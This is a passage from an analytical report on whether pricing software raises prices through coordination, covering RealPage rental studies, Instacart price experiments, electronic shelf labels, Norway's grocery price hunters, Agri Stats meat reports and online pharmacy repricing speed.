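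The government also says that more than 85% of rents were within 5% of the recommendation, but this is weak evidence that the software influenced rents. On a rent of $1,800, 5% is $90, which is more than any average overcharge economists have estimated. A manager who ignored the software and kept yesterday's rent would often have been within 5% of the recommendation.

### Adopters in the recession and the recovery

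The most detailed evidence on what happened to rents in general, which the complaint cannot establish, comes from *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026). The paper uses annual advertised rents and occupancy for 37,216 apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. Calder-Wang and Kim identified which management companies used pricing software, and which program, from archived conference surveys, press releases and social media. By 2019, about 25% of the buildings and 34% of the apartments used it, as did all 20 of the largest managers.

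This is a better record of adoption than the German fuel researchers had, since they inferred adoption from prices. Its main weakness is that it lists each building's manager only for 2019. A building that changed managers may therefore be counted as an adopter too early, which would tend to understate the differences between adopters and other buildings.

Comparing rents directly would be misleading because the buildings that use pricing software are newer and more luxurious. *Is Algorithmic Pricing Raising Your Rent?*, a project at the UC Berkeley School of Information, found that RealPage buildings charged $0.23 more per square foot after controlling for many other factors, or $207 a month on a 900-square-foot flat. A gap that large is probably due mostly to better buildings. Calder-Wang and Kim instead followed each building over time, comparing those that adopted the software with buildings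 of similar quality in the same city that never did.

In 2009, at the bottom of the recession, adopters' rents were about 4% lower than this comparison predicted. By 2015, in the recovery, they were almost 3% higher, and occupancy was 0.7 percentage points lower. Calder-Wang and Kim conclude that the software helped landlords react faster to changes in demand. Joint pricing could also explain the higher rents and lower occupancy in the recovery, but not the lower rents in the recession.

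The recession result may not mean that tenants paid less. RealPage advised its clients to stop offering discounts such as one free month on a 12-month lease. A landlord who drops that discount and cuts the advertised rent by a twelfth charges tenants the same over the year. If some adopters did this in 2009, their advertised rents would have fallen even though tenants paid the same. A real cut should have filled more flats, but the researchers' preferred estimate of the gain in occupancy, 0.4 percentage points, is within the margin of error. A simpler method gives a statistically significant gain of 0.26 points, while an estimate that uses the manager's exposure to software in other cities as an instrument gives a small, insignificant fall.

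### Neighbourhoods where rivals use the same program

Calder-Wang and Kim looked for coordination by comparing neighbourhoods within the same city. If the software only helps landlords react to demand, adopters' rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as more buildings use it. In a weak market, for instance, each additional landlord who cuts rents promptly leaves fewer tenants for landlords who already do, lowering both their rents and their occupancy. If landlords using the same program instead set prices jointly, rents should rise and occupancy should fall as the program spreads, because tenants who object to the rent have fewer independent landlords to turn to.

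When YieldStar's share of a neighbourhood's flats rose by ten percentage points, YieldStar buildings charged about 0.4% more rent and their occupancy was 0.4 percentage points lower. For LRO, the figures were 0.7% and 0.6 points.

Calder-Wang and Kim acknowledge that higher costs could produce the same pattern. New construction could too. New buildings are more likely to use the software, and where developers are finishing several towers at once, those buildings may still be filling up while rents rise with the area's popularity.

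Pooled data alone does not easily explain the LRO result. LRO users did not have YieldStar's automatic access to rivals' leases, yet the association was at least as strong among them. Some may have obtained private rents by telephone, and shared pricing methods could also affect rents without shared data.

### How the conduct test works

Calder-Wang and Kim then tested directly whether rents fitted a model in which landlords maximise profits jointly or one in which they do so individually. Using data from ten metropolitan areas, including Atlanta, Los Angeles and Seattle, they first estimated how tenants choose between buildings according to rent, size, age and quality. On average, a building that raised its rent by 1% would lose 3.26% of its tenants.

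From this the researchers could calculate the markup (the rent less the marginal cost of letting one more flat) that a profit-maximising landlord would choose. For an owner of one building acting alone, it is

markup = rent / elasticity

where the elasticity is 3.26, ignoring the minus sign. At a rent of $1,800, the markup would be $552, so the cost must be $1,248. If the landlord also took account of the profits of other buildings with the same program, the markup would be larger, because some of the tenants it drove away would move to those buildings. Suppose it were $25 larger. The same $1,800 rent would then imply a cost of $1,223.

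Researchers can't observe these costs, but they can identify factors that should be unrelated to them. The number of similar buildings nearby, for example, affects how much a landlord can charge but not what a plumber costs. If landlords price jointly and a researcher assumes they don't, the implied costs will be too high in buildings surrounded by close rivals that use the same program. If the researcher wrongly assumes joint pricing, the implied costs there will be too low. The test determines which assumption leaves the implied costs less related to these outside factors.

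For 2009 to 2017, the test favoured joint pricing among YieldStar users (test statistic 2.8) and, separately, among LRO users (2.2). Both statistics exceed the significance threshold of 1.96. The paper's text gives slightly higher numbers than its table, but they lead to the same conclusion. The result held when the researchers treated all buildings under one manager as if they had one owner.

This is evidence about a pattern of rents, and Calder-Wang and Kim call it "not forensic evidence of collusion" in their slides. The test only ranks two models, and both could be wrong. It also assumes that landlords set rents one period at a time. Testing for tacit collusion sustained by fear of retaliation would need a different model, and annual data could hardly show the retaliation.

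### The $25 and $53 estimates

In 2019, the markup under joint pricing exceeded the markup under individual pricing by an average of $24.90 a month for each flat with the software. Calder-Wang and Kim put the difference at $53 in slides they presented at a Federal Trade Commission conference six days after the date on the paper. Both figures come from the same table in the paper. The $24.90 figure treats YieldStar and LRO users as two separate groups, while the higher figure, $53.10 before rounding, is what the difference would have been if all RealPage's customers had priced jointly after the company bought LRO.

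The lower figure has better support. RealPage has said that the two programs could not access each other's databases, and the researchers found no effect of the acquisition on rents or occupancy. For 2018 and 2019, the test could not distinguish full joint pricing by the merged group from competition, although it favoured partial coordination.

The paper's annual total of $1.5 billion appears to be an arithmetical error. At $24.90 a month for each of 4.2 million flats nationwide, the total is about $105 million a month, which matches the paper's monthly figure, or $1.26 billion a year. Applying the average from ten metropolitan areas to the whole country creates more uncertainty than this error. The total also leaves out any increases by landlords without the software, who may have raised rents because their rivals did.

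### Why the White House estimate is higher

In December 2024 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that tenants in buildings using pricing software paid an average of $70 a month more in 2023 because of price coordination.

| Estimate | Extra rent per flat per month | Share of rent | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calder-Wang and Kim, YieldStar and LRO separate, 2019 | $24.90 | 1.4% | $1.26 billion |
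| Calder-Wang and Kim, all RealPage customers together, 2019 | $53.10 | 3.0% | $2.7 billion |
| CEA, 2023 | $70 | 4% | $3.8 billion |

The CEA assumed coordination rather than testing for it, citing Calder-Wang and Kim's earlier results, and calculated what it would cost. Its method, described in an appendix, uses two elasticities from the 2024 draft of their paper, 4.79 for a single building and 1.93 for all apartment buildings together. The CEA assumed that the elasticity for a program's users lies between the two, in proportion to their share of the city's larger apartment buildings.

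If 20% of the flats use one program, for example, the group's elasticity is 4.79 − 0.2 × (4.79 − 1.93) = 4.22. At a rent of $1,800, the markup is $427 and the cost is $1,373. A landlord with the same cost but an elasticity of 4.79 would charge $1,736, so the tenant pays $64 extra.

The result depends heavily on the 1.93 figure, which may be too low. In the 2026 version of the paper, 79% of tenants who leave one large building over its rent go to smaller buildings, houses and other rentals outside the data. If all the large buildings raised rents by 1%, they should lose about 79% of 3.26%, or 2.6% of their tenants. Calder-Wang and Kim report a loss of 1.3%, and differences between buildings seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. If the 2024 figure has the same problem, the CEA overstated how much power landlords gain by acting together. Replacing 1.93 with 3.8, which is 79% of 4.79, would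 cut the extra rent in the example from $64 to $21. Calder-Wang and Kim's own estimate of $25 doesn't have this problem because they calculated markups from the full pattern of switching between buildings.

That pattern also qualifies the idea of housing as an essential good. Many tenants can leave a professionally managed block for a small landlord's house, so landlords using software that covers only the large blocks cannot fully exploit people's need for housing.

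### Full buildings and shared occupancy data

*Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, by Doane, Froeb and colleagues, criticizes the case against RealPage and argues that landlords gain little from coordinating rents. Joint pricing normally raises profits because some tenants driven out of one building move to another in the group. But each building has a fixed number of flats, and a full one can't take in those tenants, so most of the advantage disappears. The paper bases its conclusion on high occupancy in American apartments, which was 94.3% in February 2026.

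*Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over* (Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, 2026) models how sharing occupancy data can make landlords compete harder. It compares landlords who know only their own vacancies, landlords who know everyone's, and landlords who maximise joint profit. In the model, a landlord raises the rent on seeing that a rival is full and cuts it on seeing that the rival has many empty flats, and the rival responds. On average, rents are lower when landlords know everyone's vacancies than when they know only their own. Better forecasts lower rents further, because a landlord who is less uncertain about future demand has less reason to keep a flat empty in the hope of a tenant who will pay more.

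Froeb and Tschantz have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases, as their article discloses. Their point about capacity is a plausible explanation for why Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate is only about 1.4% of rent, but it does not show that the estimate is wrong. At 94.3% occupancy, a building of 200 flats has about 11 empty, enough to take in quite a few of a neighbour's tenants. Occupancy also depends partly on pricing, and the government describes software that allowed more flats to stay empty.

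The model's result on shared data depends on how landlords use the data. In the model, they cut rents freely when a rival has empty flats. If the government is right about the limits on cuts, YieldStar and AIRM often stopped recommended rents from falling when this happened. In that case, the model may describe a useful product, but not the one in the complaint. The result is also a calculation from assumed demand, not an estimate from actual rents.

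### Separating better information from collusion

Even if RealPage's data raised rents in some places, landlords may have acted independently after learning from it that demand was stronger than they thought. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are developing a way to distinguish this from collusion without knowing exactly what each landlord knew.

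A preliminary January 2026 draft works backwards from observed rents to landlords' costs. Allowing for every possible state of landlords' knowledge, it calculates the range of costs at which those rents would be profitable for landlords who each care only about their own profit in a single period. If the true costs plausibly fall in that range, better information could explain the rents. Otherwise, the explanation must include something more, such as a threat to punish landlords who undercut. The abstract doesn't estimate how much of the rent increase comes from better information and how much from other causes.

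Even a finding that information could explain the rents would not rule out that a common supplier had raised them. The method is based on Bayes correlated equilibrium, which covers any set of private recommendations that each recipient would follow out of self-interest. There are many such sets, and a common supplier could choose the one with the highest rents. Landlords would follow the recommendations without any threat of retaliation, and tenants would pay more because of the supplier's choice.

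### Shared software and separate agents

Rent data from the years before RealPage bought LRO fit joint pricing among landlords using the same program better than individual pricing. The extra cost to tenants was probably closer to 1% or 2% of rent than to 4%. The cause is much less certain. Calder-Wang and Kim mention that a designer might have set the program to maximize joint profit, but also that a simple statistical error could have much the same effect. If competing landlords change rents in step, like the identical programs that Hansen and colleagues studied, their software may estimate that tenants hardly respond to rent and recommend excessive rents to all of them.

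Landlords may also have coordinated some rents themselves. According to the government, Camden's director of revenue management collected private information from at least four competitors in 2020, and Camden then raised its cap on renewal increases to match the increases one of them was getting. If landlords exchanged such information by email and telephone in earlier years, some of the joint pricing in the data would have happened without software. The CEA concedes that its estimate would not apply to such coordination.

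This evidence is of limited use for judging landlords who each run their own agent. The closest evidence is a comparison between YieldStar and LRO users before 2018, when the programs had different owners. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant sign that the two groups priced jointly, although the test statistic of 1.92 was close to the 1.96 threshold for favouring a small degree of coordination. Both programs mainly recommended prices to managers, and neither was a language-model agent. A landlord who had built a pricing agent privately would probably appear in these data as having no pricing software.

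## Groceries: price tests, electronic shelf labels and competitor tracking

The evidence on groceries concerns three practices. An online platform tested different prices on different shoppers, supermarkets replaced paper price tags with electronic ones, and grocery chains and meat companies tracked what their competitors charged. Only competitor tracking bears directly on collusion, because a seller must learn of a rival's price cut to respond to it. The other two matter mainly because they affect how finely and how quickly a grocer can change its prices.

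### Price tests on Instacart

Instacart is an American platform for ordering groceries from supermarkets. In 2022 it bought Eversight, whose software runs price experiments for retailers. *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes an investigation of these experiments by Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive think tank, together with Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union.

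In each of five sessions in September 2025, volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items from the same store into their Instacart baskets at the same time and took screenshots of the prices. Of the 437 shoppers, 193 sent records complete enough to use. About 74% of the items appeared at more than one price, and some appeared at five. The gap between the lowest and highest price for those items averaged 13% and reached 23%. Whole baskets differed by about 7%. At a Safeway in Seattle, some shoppers saw a total of $114.34 and others $123.93.

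The three groups calculated that such differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, or 7% of what Instacart says such a family spends on groceries. That is the gap between a family that always gets the highest total and one that always gets the lowest, so a typical family would lose much less. Whether it would lose anything depends on what the store would have charged without the test. In Seattle, 62% of the shoppers saw a box of crackers at $4.89, 22% saw it at $4.69, and the rest saw $4.31 or $3.99. The average was $4.73, which is 16 cents below the regular price if that was $4.89, but 74 cents above it if that was $3.99. Instacart told the researchers that most customers see the standard price, which suggests that the regular price of the crackers was $4.89.

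The test could not show whether Instacart used personal data. The researchers compared prices by age, race, gender and income, and in some sessions by how often people had used Instacart, and found no statistically significant differences. This fits Instacart's reply that it assigned shoppers to price groups at random. But each session had fewer than 40 usable records on average, the volunteers were not representative of American shoppers, and the researchers could not see other data Instacart might have used, such as past purchases. Instacart did say that brands advertising on its platform may use behavioural data to decide on discounts.

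Instacart also said that only ten retailers took part and that retailers set their own prices. Target, whose stores were used in two of the sessions, said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it had copied Target's public prices, added a charge and tested how large that charge should be. On 22 December 2025 it announced the end of the whole programme, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Retailers can still compare prices between stores or between weeks.

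Price tests of this kind may make tacit collusion less likely, because a seller that varies its prices at random learns how many customers it loses when it alone charges more. When John Asker and his colleagues gave simulated sellers similar knowledge, prices fell to the competitive level. The risk would be greater if one supplier pooled results from rival chains and used them to set prices for all of them. A smaller check in November found similar price differences at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts, so Instacart's platform carried tests for competing chains. No one can tell from screenshots of prices, though, whether it pooled the results.

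### Electronic shelf labels

An electronic shelf label is a small screen that a store can update from a computer, without sending anyone to change a paper tag. Critics worry that supermarkets will use the labels for surge pricing, such as raising the price of ice cream on a hot afternoon and lowering it again in the evening.

Ioannis Stamatopoulos, Robert Sanders, Robert Bray and their co-authors looked for such surges in five years of data from an unnamed American grocery chain, which adopted electronic shelf labels in 2022. The data included more than 180 million observations of individual products, according to UC San Diego's *New Research Debunks Fears of Supermarket Surge Pricing with Electronic Shelf Labels* (2025). Jacobs, in *New study finds little evidence of surge pricing*, reports that temporary price increases affected 0.005% of products on a given day before the change and 0.0006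 percentage points more after it. In a store with 20,000 products, that would be one product a day before the labels and one extra product about every eight days afterwards. By comparison, Coupons in the News' *Nothing to Fear Here* (2025) reports that a store changed about 4.5% of its ordinary prices on an average day, which would be 900 in a store of that size.

These figures count only temporary increases, so they would not include a lasting rise of any size. If two supermarkets tacitly coordinated to keep eggs at $5 all year, for example, there would be no surges to count. The figures therefore cannot establish the claim in the university's announcement that digital pricing technology is not leading to higher prices at the checkout.

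The result also reflects how one chain chose to use its labels, and a store that let an agent set its prices might use them differently. Stamatopoulos argues in McCombs School of Business' *Digital Shelf Labels* that pricing in response to passing events would be technically difficult because shoppers' responses to prices are so hard to measure. That is a good reason to expect little from the labels alone, but Instacart's experiments were designed to measure those responses. None of the five stores in the Instacart test had electronic labels at the time. A chain with both electronic labels and a way to run such experiments could test prices online and apply the results in its aisles within seconds.

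### Markdowns and food waste

The labels have a clearer benefit for food that is about to expire. Suppose a shop has ten pots of yoghurt that expire tonight. It would sell four at the usual price of $2 or nine at $1, so cutting the price brings in $9 instead of $8 and leaves one pot to throw away instead of six. With paper tags, the staff time to change the price might cost more than the extra dollar.

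*Digital Labels Can Help Grocers Waste Less Food*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a study by Stamatopoulos, Sanders and Naveed Chehrazi of two European chains as they introduced electronic labels. A British chain used the labels for 940 perishable products, showing the usual price and adding discounts as the food neared its expiry date. Its stores changed prices 54% more often. The second chain also adopted barcodes that, unlike ordinary ones, record details such as packaging and expiry dates. Without them, a store's computer may show that ten yoghurts are in stock but not that six expire tonight.

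More frequent markdowns should reduce waste, but a 54% increase in price changes doesn't measure how much food was saved. Some shoppers who take the discounted yoghurt would otherwise have bought a fresh one, which may then go unsold. The reduction in waste therefore depends on how many discounted sales add to the total sold.

A store can get this benefit without an autonomous pricing agent. A fixed rule, such as taking 30% off two days before expiry, needs only the store's own stock records, so a ban on using rivals' prices would still allow it. A ban on all pricing software would prevent such markdowns unless it made an exception for them.

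Shops can also use quick price changes to match their competitors. REMA 1000, a Norwegian chain, lowers the prices of 50 to 300 items a day and raises prices only when its stores are closed, according to RetailWire's *Dynamic pricing*. Its head of pricing, Partap Sandhu, described a "race to the bottom" in which REMA takes perhaps 10 cents off a product and its competitors do the same. The Norwegian competition authority thinks the way the chains kept track of each other harmed competition.

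### Norway's price hunters

REMA 1000, Coop and Norgesgruppen make 95% of grocery sales in Norway. The Norwegian Competition Authority traces the case back to 2007, when the research company ACNielsen stopped sending the chains weekly price reports after the authority warned that the practice might be illegal. In 2010 the chains adopted a standard for advertisements that compare prices, which let each chain send people into the others' stores to check the prices it advertised. In 2011 they agreed that these "price hunters" could collect large quantities of prices with hand scanners, and in 2012 they widened the hunters' access again.

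*Matkjedenes prisjegere i retten* (Olaisen and Sandøy, 2026) reports that the hunters sent prices to head office, often several times a day. The state accepts that a chain may watch its competitors' prices, but objects to the cooperation and its scale, which the government's lawyer, Lisa-Mari Moen Jünge, described as almost industrial. Using frozen pizza as an example, she argued that a chain gains little by cutting the price if it knows the others will soon follow, and loses little by raising the price if it expects them to do the same. The scanners did not help shoppers find the cheapest pizza.

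The chains say that price hunting has lowered prices. Coop's lawyers argue that the authorities rely on theory, and several chains have submitted their own analyses. Matching can spread one price cut quickly and still give every chain less reason to start the next one, so Sandhu's description of a race to the bottom does not settle whether price hunting lowered prices. To find out which effect is larger, a court would have to compare actual prices with what they would have been without the agreement. The authority's summary gives no estimate of how much more shoppers paid.

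The Norwegian Competition Authority originally proposed fines of 21 billion kroner and argued that the chains had intended to restrict competition. In January 2024 it dropped the claim about intent and argued only that their cooperation had the effect of restricting competition. That August it announced fines totalling 4.9 billion kroner, or about €420 million, in *Coop, Norgesgruppen and Rema fined 4.9 billion NOK*, and ordered the chains to end the cooperation. The Competition Appeals Tribunal unanimously upheld the decision in August 2025.

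The chains then went to the Gulating Court of Appeal, where a ten-week hearing began on 12 October 2026 (Kausland and Litland, 2026, *Prisjegersaken starter i Gulating lagmannsrett i dag*). Coop was still fighting the fine in late November (Madsen, 2026, *Iskolde midt i retssag*). The ruling may improve the public evidence less than hoped, because the court hears some of the most important evidence behind closed doors (Litland, 2026, *Reagerer på hemmelighold i prisjegersaken*).

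The Norwegian case involved no pricing agent, and it depends on an agreement to let price hunters scan prices in stores. Software that reads prices from a competitor's website needs no such agreement, as Instacart showed when it copied Target's prices. If two chains each ran an agent that did this, they could track each other's prices more closely than the price hunters did. An authority could not rely on the Norwegian case against them unless it found some other form of cooperation.

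### Agri Stats and the price of meat

Supermarkets also pay more for their stock if their suppliers coordinate. Agri Stats, an Indiana company, collected prices, costs and output from the accounting systems of American meat processors and sent the processors detailed reports of the data. The federal government sued Agri Stats in September 2023, and six states joined the suit.

According to the Department of Justice, the weekly sales reports compared very similar products, such as boneless chicken breast in one type of packaging. They showed each processor how its price compared with the national average and the most expensive quarter of the market, how it ranked, and how much more it could earn by charging the average. The prices were 6 to 13 days old. Some categories contained only two processors, so each could closely estimate the other's price from the average. Agri Stats refused to sell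 the reports to grocery stores and restaurants, which could have used them to bargain.

Reports like these can push prices up even if each processor aims only for the average. Suppose three processors charge $2.90, $3.00 and $3.10 a pound. The cheapest raises its price to the average of $3.00, which lifts the average to $3.03. If the two processors now below the average move up to it, the average rises to nearly $3.06. If this continues and nobody cuts prices, all three prices approach $3.10.

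The complaint, reprinted in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), alleges that Tyson did something similar. In January 2010 it was charging 3.8 cents a pound less than the average for packaged fresh chicken and set out to close the gap. An executive complained that competitors were raising their prices too, so Tyson had to raise its own faster. By May 2012 its average price for these products had risen by more than 20%. Executives at Tyson and the pork company Smithfield testified that they knew of no case where their sales teams had used the reports to lower a price.

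Marc Rysman, the government's economic expert, found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price the reports marked as low as they were to lower one marked as high. He also estimated how prices changed when the reports started or stopped, controlling for other influences.

| Event | Estimated change in price |
|---|---|
| Pork processors stop taking part | Down by up to 14.7% |
| Turkey processors stop taking part | Down by up to 13.6% |
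| Bacon reports begin | Up by more than 20% |
| Bacon reports end | Down by about 8.6% |

These are large effects, but no court tested them at a trial. Agri Stats suspended its pork and turkey reports because of private lawsuits, and processors facing price-fixing claims might have cut prices with or without the reports. The bacon estimates partly avoid this problem because they cover both the start and the end of the reports. But a rise of 20% followed by a fall of 8.6% leaves prices about 10% above where they began, so either the processors kept some of their gains or something else was raising the price. The figures are for what processors charged their customers, so the percentage increase for shoppers would probably be smaller.

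The trial was due in May 2026, according to Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026), but the parties settled that month. Under the proposed judgment, Agri Stats must stop its sales reports, may not give processors information that is on average less than 45 days old, and must offer most of its remaining reports to meat buyers. It must follow these terms while the court decides whether to approve them, which the court does not appear to have done by early December. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group, told Agri-Pulse, in *Proposed settlement would limit Agri Stats reporting*, that processors now have a reason to share more data publicly instead. Requiring Agri Stats to sell reports to buyers has a similar weakness, because information that helps a supermarket bargain can also help a processor notice a rival's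 price cut.

Private cases have also ended in settlements. In September, a judge gave final approval to a settlement between Agri Stats and direct buyers of pork, as Vickers reported in *Agri Stats settlement ends direct purchasers' US pork price-fixing claims* (2026). In November, another judge approved settlements of about $90 million involving six turkey producers, according to PYMNTS's *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements* (2026).

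### Thousands of products and hidden discounts

None of this evidence shows pricing algorithms producing tacit collusion in groceries. In both Norway and the meat industry, people set the prices, and the companies had arranged to share information. WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) notes that the meat reports were ordinary benchmarking rather than algorithmic pricing. The cases make it plausible that closer tracking can raise food prices, but they offer little evidence of what agents would do with prices they had gathered independently.

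Tacit collusion should be harder for supermarkets than for filling stations. A station posts a few prices on a sign, so a cut is easy to recognise. A supermarket has thousands of prices, and it may lower one because the food is about to expire, because the manufacturer is paying for a promotion, or because it wants to take customers from a competitor. A rival that responded to every cut would start price wars by mistake, while one that ignored most of them would give competitors many chances to undercut it.

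Loyalty discounts make undercutting even harder to detect, and so more tempting, because competitors can see the shelf label but not the coupon on a customer's phone. But a shop that reprices every day would still value future profits enough to keep its prices up even if rivals missed most cuts, so hidden discounts alone would not make collusion unprofitable. The greater obstacle to collusion is probably that chains must reach a common understanding of which prices to keep up and which cuts to tolerate. Laws against personalised pricing, such as Maryland's for groceries, could make that understanding slightly easier to reach if chains responded by dropping individual discounts.

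Software may weaken the protection against price coordination that comes from selling so many products. Norwegian chains can already follow large numbers of prices with hand scanners, and an agent could do so continuously. Chains could also coordinate prices on a few dozen staples that shoppers buy every week and keep competing on everything else. Bread and milk would then cost more, which would hurt poor households most, while the average price of all groceries might barely change.

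The same features make collusion hard for researchers to detect. Suppose a supermarket buys a product for $4 and raises its shelf price from $4.70 to $5, but starts giving half its customers 60 cents off with a loyalty card. Customers still pay $4.70 on average, and the average margin is still 70 cents, but a record of shelf prices would show an increase. For a study like the German one on fuel, researchers would need the prices customers paid, the wholesale cost of each product, and the date each competing store adopted its pricing software.

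## Medicines: online pharmacies, discount cards and regulated prices

Unlike a supermarket, which sets most of its own shelf prices, a pharmacy often has little say over what a prescription medicine costs, because the manufacturer, the patient's insurer and sometimes the state have already set the price. A pharmacy's pricing agent can therefore affect only the prices that the pharmacy itself controls.

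### Who sets the price

In the United States, a drug's manufacturer sets its list price, and insurers and employers hire pharmacy benefit managers to negotiate with manufacturers and pharmacies. For an insured patient, the benefit manager's contract with the pharmacy determines what the pharmacy receives, and the insurance plan determines how much of that the patient pays. The pharmacy's own price matters mainly to people who pay cash.

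Even when customers pay cash, someone other than the pharmacy often helps set the price. GoodRx, an American company that compares medicine prices and offers discount codes, says in a 2026 quarterly report that nearly all benefit managers also negotiate cash prices with pharmacies. A customer who shows a GoodRx code at the counter pays the negotiated price instead of the pharmacy's own. Manufacturers can also use GoodRx to set a cash price and fund part of it. Revenue from the division that includes this service rose from $35 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $62 million in the second quarter of 2026, while revenue from ordinary prescription discounts fell from $143 million to $106 million.

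In many other countries the state sets or caps medicine prices. German rules, for example, require every pharmacy to charge the same price for a given prescription medicine, so a pricing agent would have nothing to decide. Pharmacies there can set their own prices for most non-prescription medicines.

Retail pricing agents therefore have the most freedom to set prices for non-prescription medicines and the pharmacy's own cash prices. *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox* (Chen, 2026) lists over-the-counter drugs among the goods that algorithms now commonly price. But many of the most essential medicines need a prescription, and when one is overpriced, the cause may have nothing to do with retail software. The Federal Trade Commission accused the largest American benefit managers of inflating insulin prices through the rebates they negotiated, and CVS Caremark agreed to change its practices,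 according to Law360's *CVS Caremark Settles Out Of FTC Suit Over Insulin Pricing*. Keeping pricing agents out of pharmacies would not have changed those rebates.

### Allergy medicines at five online retailers

The best evidence on retail pricing software for medicines comes from non-prescription allergy drugs. For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) collected hourly prices for seven brands, including Claritin and Zyrtec, at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. They call the retailers A to E without saying which is which, but A is almost certainly Amazon because it sells allergy drugs only online.

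Retailers A and B could change prices within the hour, C once a day in the early morning, and D and E once a week, just after midnight on Sunday. On an average day, A changed the prices of 37% of its products and C fewer than 1%.

Brown and MacKay tested whether the fast retailers were responding to the slow ones by comparing weeks in which D changed a product's price with weeks in which it could have done so but did not. In the three days after a change by D, A made 0.77 extra changes to its price for the same product, 13% more than its average for such a period. B made 0.32 extra changes, 34% more than its average. The extra changes came after D's and not before, so A and B were probably responding to D rather than to some event that affected everyone. The test counted price changes but did not measure their direction or size.

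Faster retailers also charged less for identical products. The table compares each retailer's prices with A's. The last two columns show how much the differences in speed raised each retailer's price and profit, as estimated by the model described below.

| Retailer | Can change prices | Price compared with A | Estimated effect on its price | Estimated effect on its profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
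| A | Within the hour | – | +4.5% | +22.0% |
| B | Within the hour | +6.6% | +10.1% | +6.4% |
| C | Daily | +9.6% | +5.1% | +11.1% |
| D | Weekly | +28% | +1.9% | +4.5% |
| E | Weekly | +33% | +1.7% | +3.8% |

Delivery costs do not explain the price gaps. A bottle of 90 tablets costs about as much to ship as a bottle of 30, so the part of the price that does not depend on the number of tablets gives a rough upper limit on shipping and distribution costs. That part averaged about $5 a package and was not consistently higher at the expensive retailers.

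### Why a slow seller stops cutting prices

MacKay and Weinstein point out that when the same packet of Allegra sells for $17, $14 and $13, all three prices may be too high, although a shopper will probably think $13 is the competitive price. This can happen because a price cut wins few customers if a rival's software soon follows it, as with the filling station that had a faster rival. In Brown and MacKay's model, much depends on how long the rival takes to respond.

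In their example, two sellers have no costs, and each sells

1 − its own price + its rival's price

Total sales are always 2, unless prices get so high that some buyers go without. If both sellers choose prices at the same time, each charges 1 and earns 1.

Now suppose one seller can change its price only on Sundays, while the other has software that can respond during the week. The fast seller's most profitable price is half of (1 + the slow seller's price), so when the slow seller changes its price, the fast seller moves its own in the same direction by half as much. The sooner it can respond, the higher both prices are.

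| When the fast seller can respond | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not until next Sunday | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Halfway through the week | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| After two days | 1.31 | 1.16 | 1.11 | 1.34 |
| At once | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.56 |

This is not collusion in the usual sense, because the fast seller charges whatever earns it the most that week and would do the same even if neither seller cared about the future. A ban on learning systems would leave this mechanism in place, since a fixed rule based on the rival's price is enough to produce it.

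In the model, buying faster software to catch up would leave the slow seller worse off, because two equally fast sellers with no fixed rules would both go back to charging 1. In the halfway case, a seller would give up as much as 8% of its profit to stay slow. Software companies also sell different speeds. In a letter to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, MacKay and Brown describe a repricing service that charges $249 a month to respond to competitors within 90 seconds and $79 a month for hourly repricing.

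Prices can go higher if both sellers commit to pricing rules. Suppose each programs its software to charge 1 plus a third of its rival's price. Both will charge 1.50, the monopoly price in this example, and each will earn 1.50. If one seller cuts its price to 1.20, its rival's software lowers the rival's price only to 1.40. That small response is enough to make the cut unprofitable, because the first seller now earns 1.44 instead of 1.50. It would have earned 1.56 if its rival had not responded.

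This would make it hard for an inspector to identify the harmful rule without a good estimate of demand. The ordinary competitive response in the example, charging 0.5 plus half of the rival's price, follows a rival's cuts more closely than the rule that keeps prices at the monopoly level. However, the theory doesn't predict that sellers will end up with the harmful rule, because other rules of the same form can support almost any price, including low ones. Brown and MacKay argue that high prices are more likely, partly because sellers in their simulations usually reached them by trying out rules and keeping the profitable ones.

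In a later paper, *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025), Brown and MacKay find that a single fast seller can push prices up by committing to a rule for several periods, even if its rival cares only about current profit. Buyers can end up worse off than under full collusion. As with the random seller of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, one firm's choice of software is enough to raise prices.

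### How much the difference in speed costs shoppers

To estimate the effect on real prices, Brown and MacKay fitted a version of the model to the five retailers and calculated what the retailers would charge if they all set prices at the same time. They found that differences in pricing speed raised average prices by 5.2% and the retailers' total profit by 9.6%. On a $20 packet, the increase is about $1. Shoppers bought only 0.9% less, so most of the extra profit came from the higher prices they paid. If the effect were the same for all personal care products, it would cost the five retailers' online customers about $300 million a year, but that category also includes cosmetics.

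The 5.2% comes from a model that assumes the mechanism works, not from prices observed before and after a retailer bought faster software. The researchers had to estimate market shares from Google searches, and they assumed that every faster retailer could respond before a slower one had sold much. In their data, however, the fast retailers took two to three days to respond to a weekly price change. In the example above, a two-day delay reduces the increase in the slow seller's price from 50% to 31%, so the 5.2% estimate is probably too high.

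The lower prices of faster retailers are also weaker evidence than they seem. In the fitted model, E charges 32% more than A. Without the differences in speed, E would charge 36% more, because A's price would fall further than E's. So in the model, the large gap between A and the weekly retailers exists because the weekly retailers' customers are less ready to switch, rather than because of software. Speed accounts for most of the much smaller gap between A and B.

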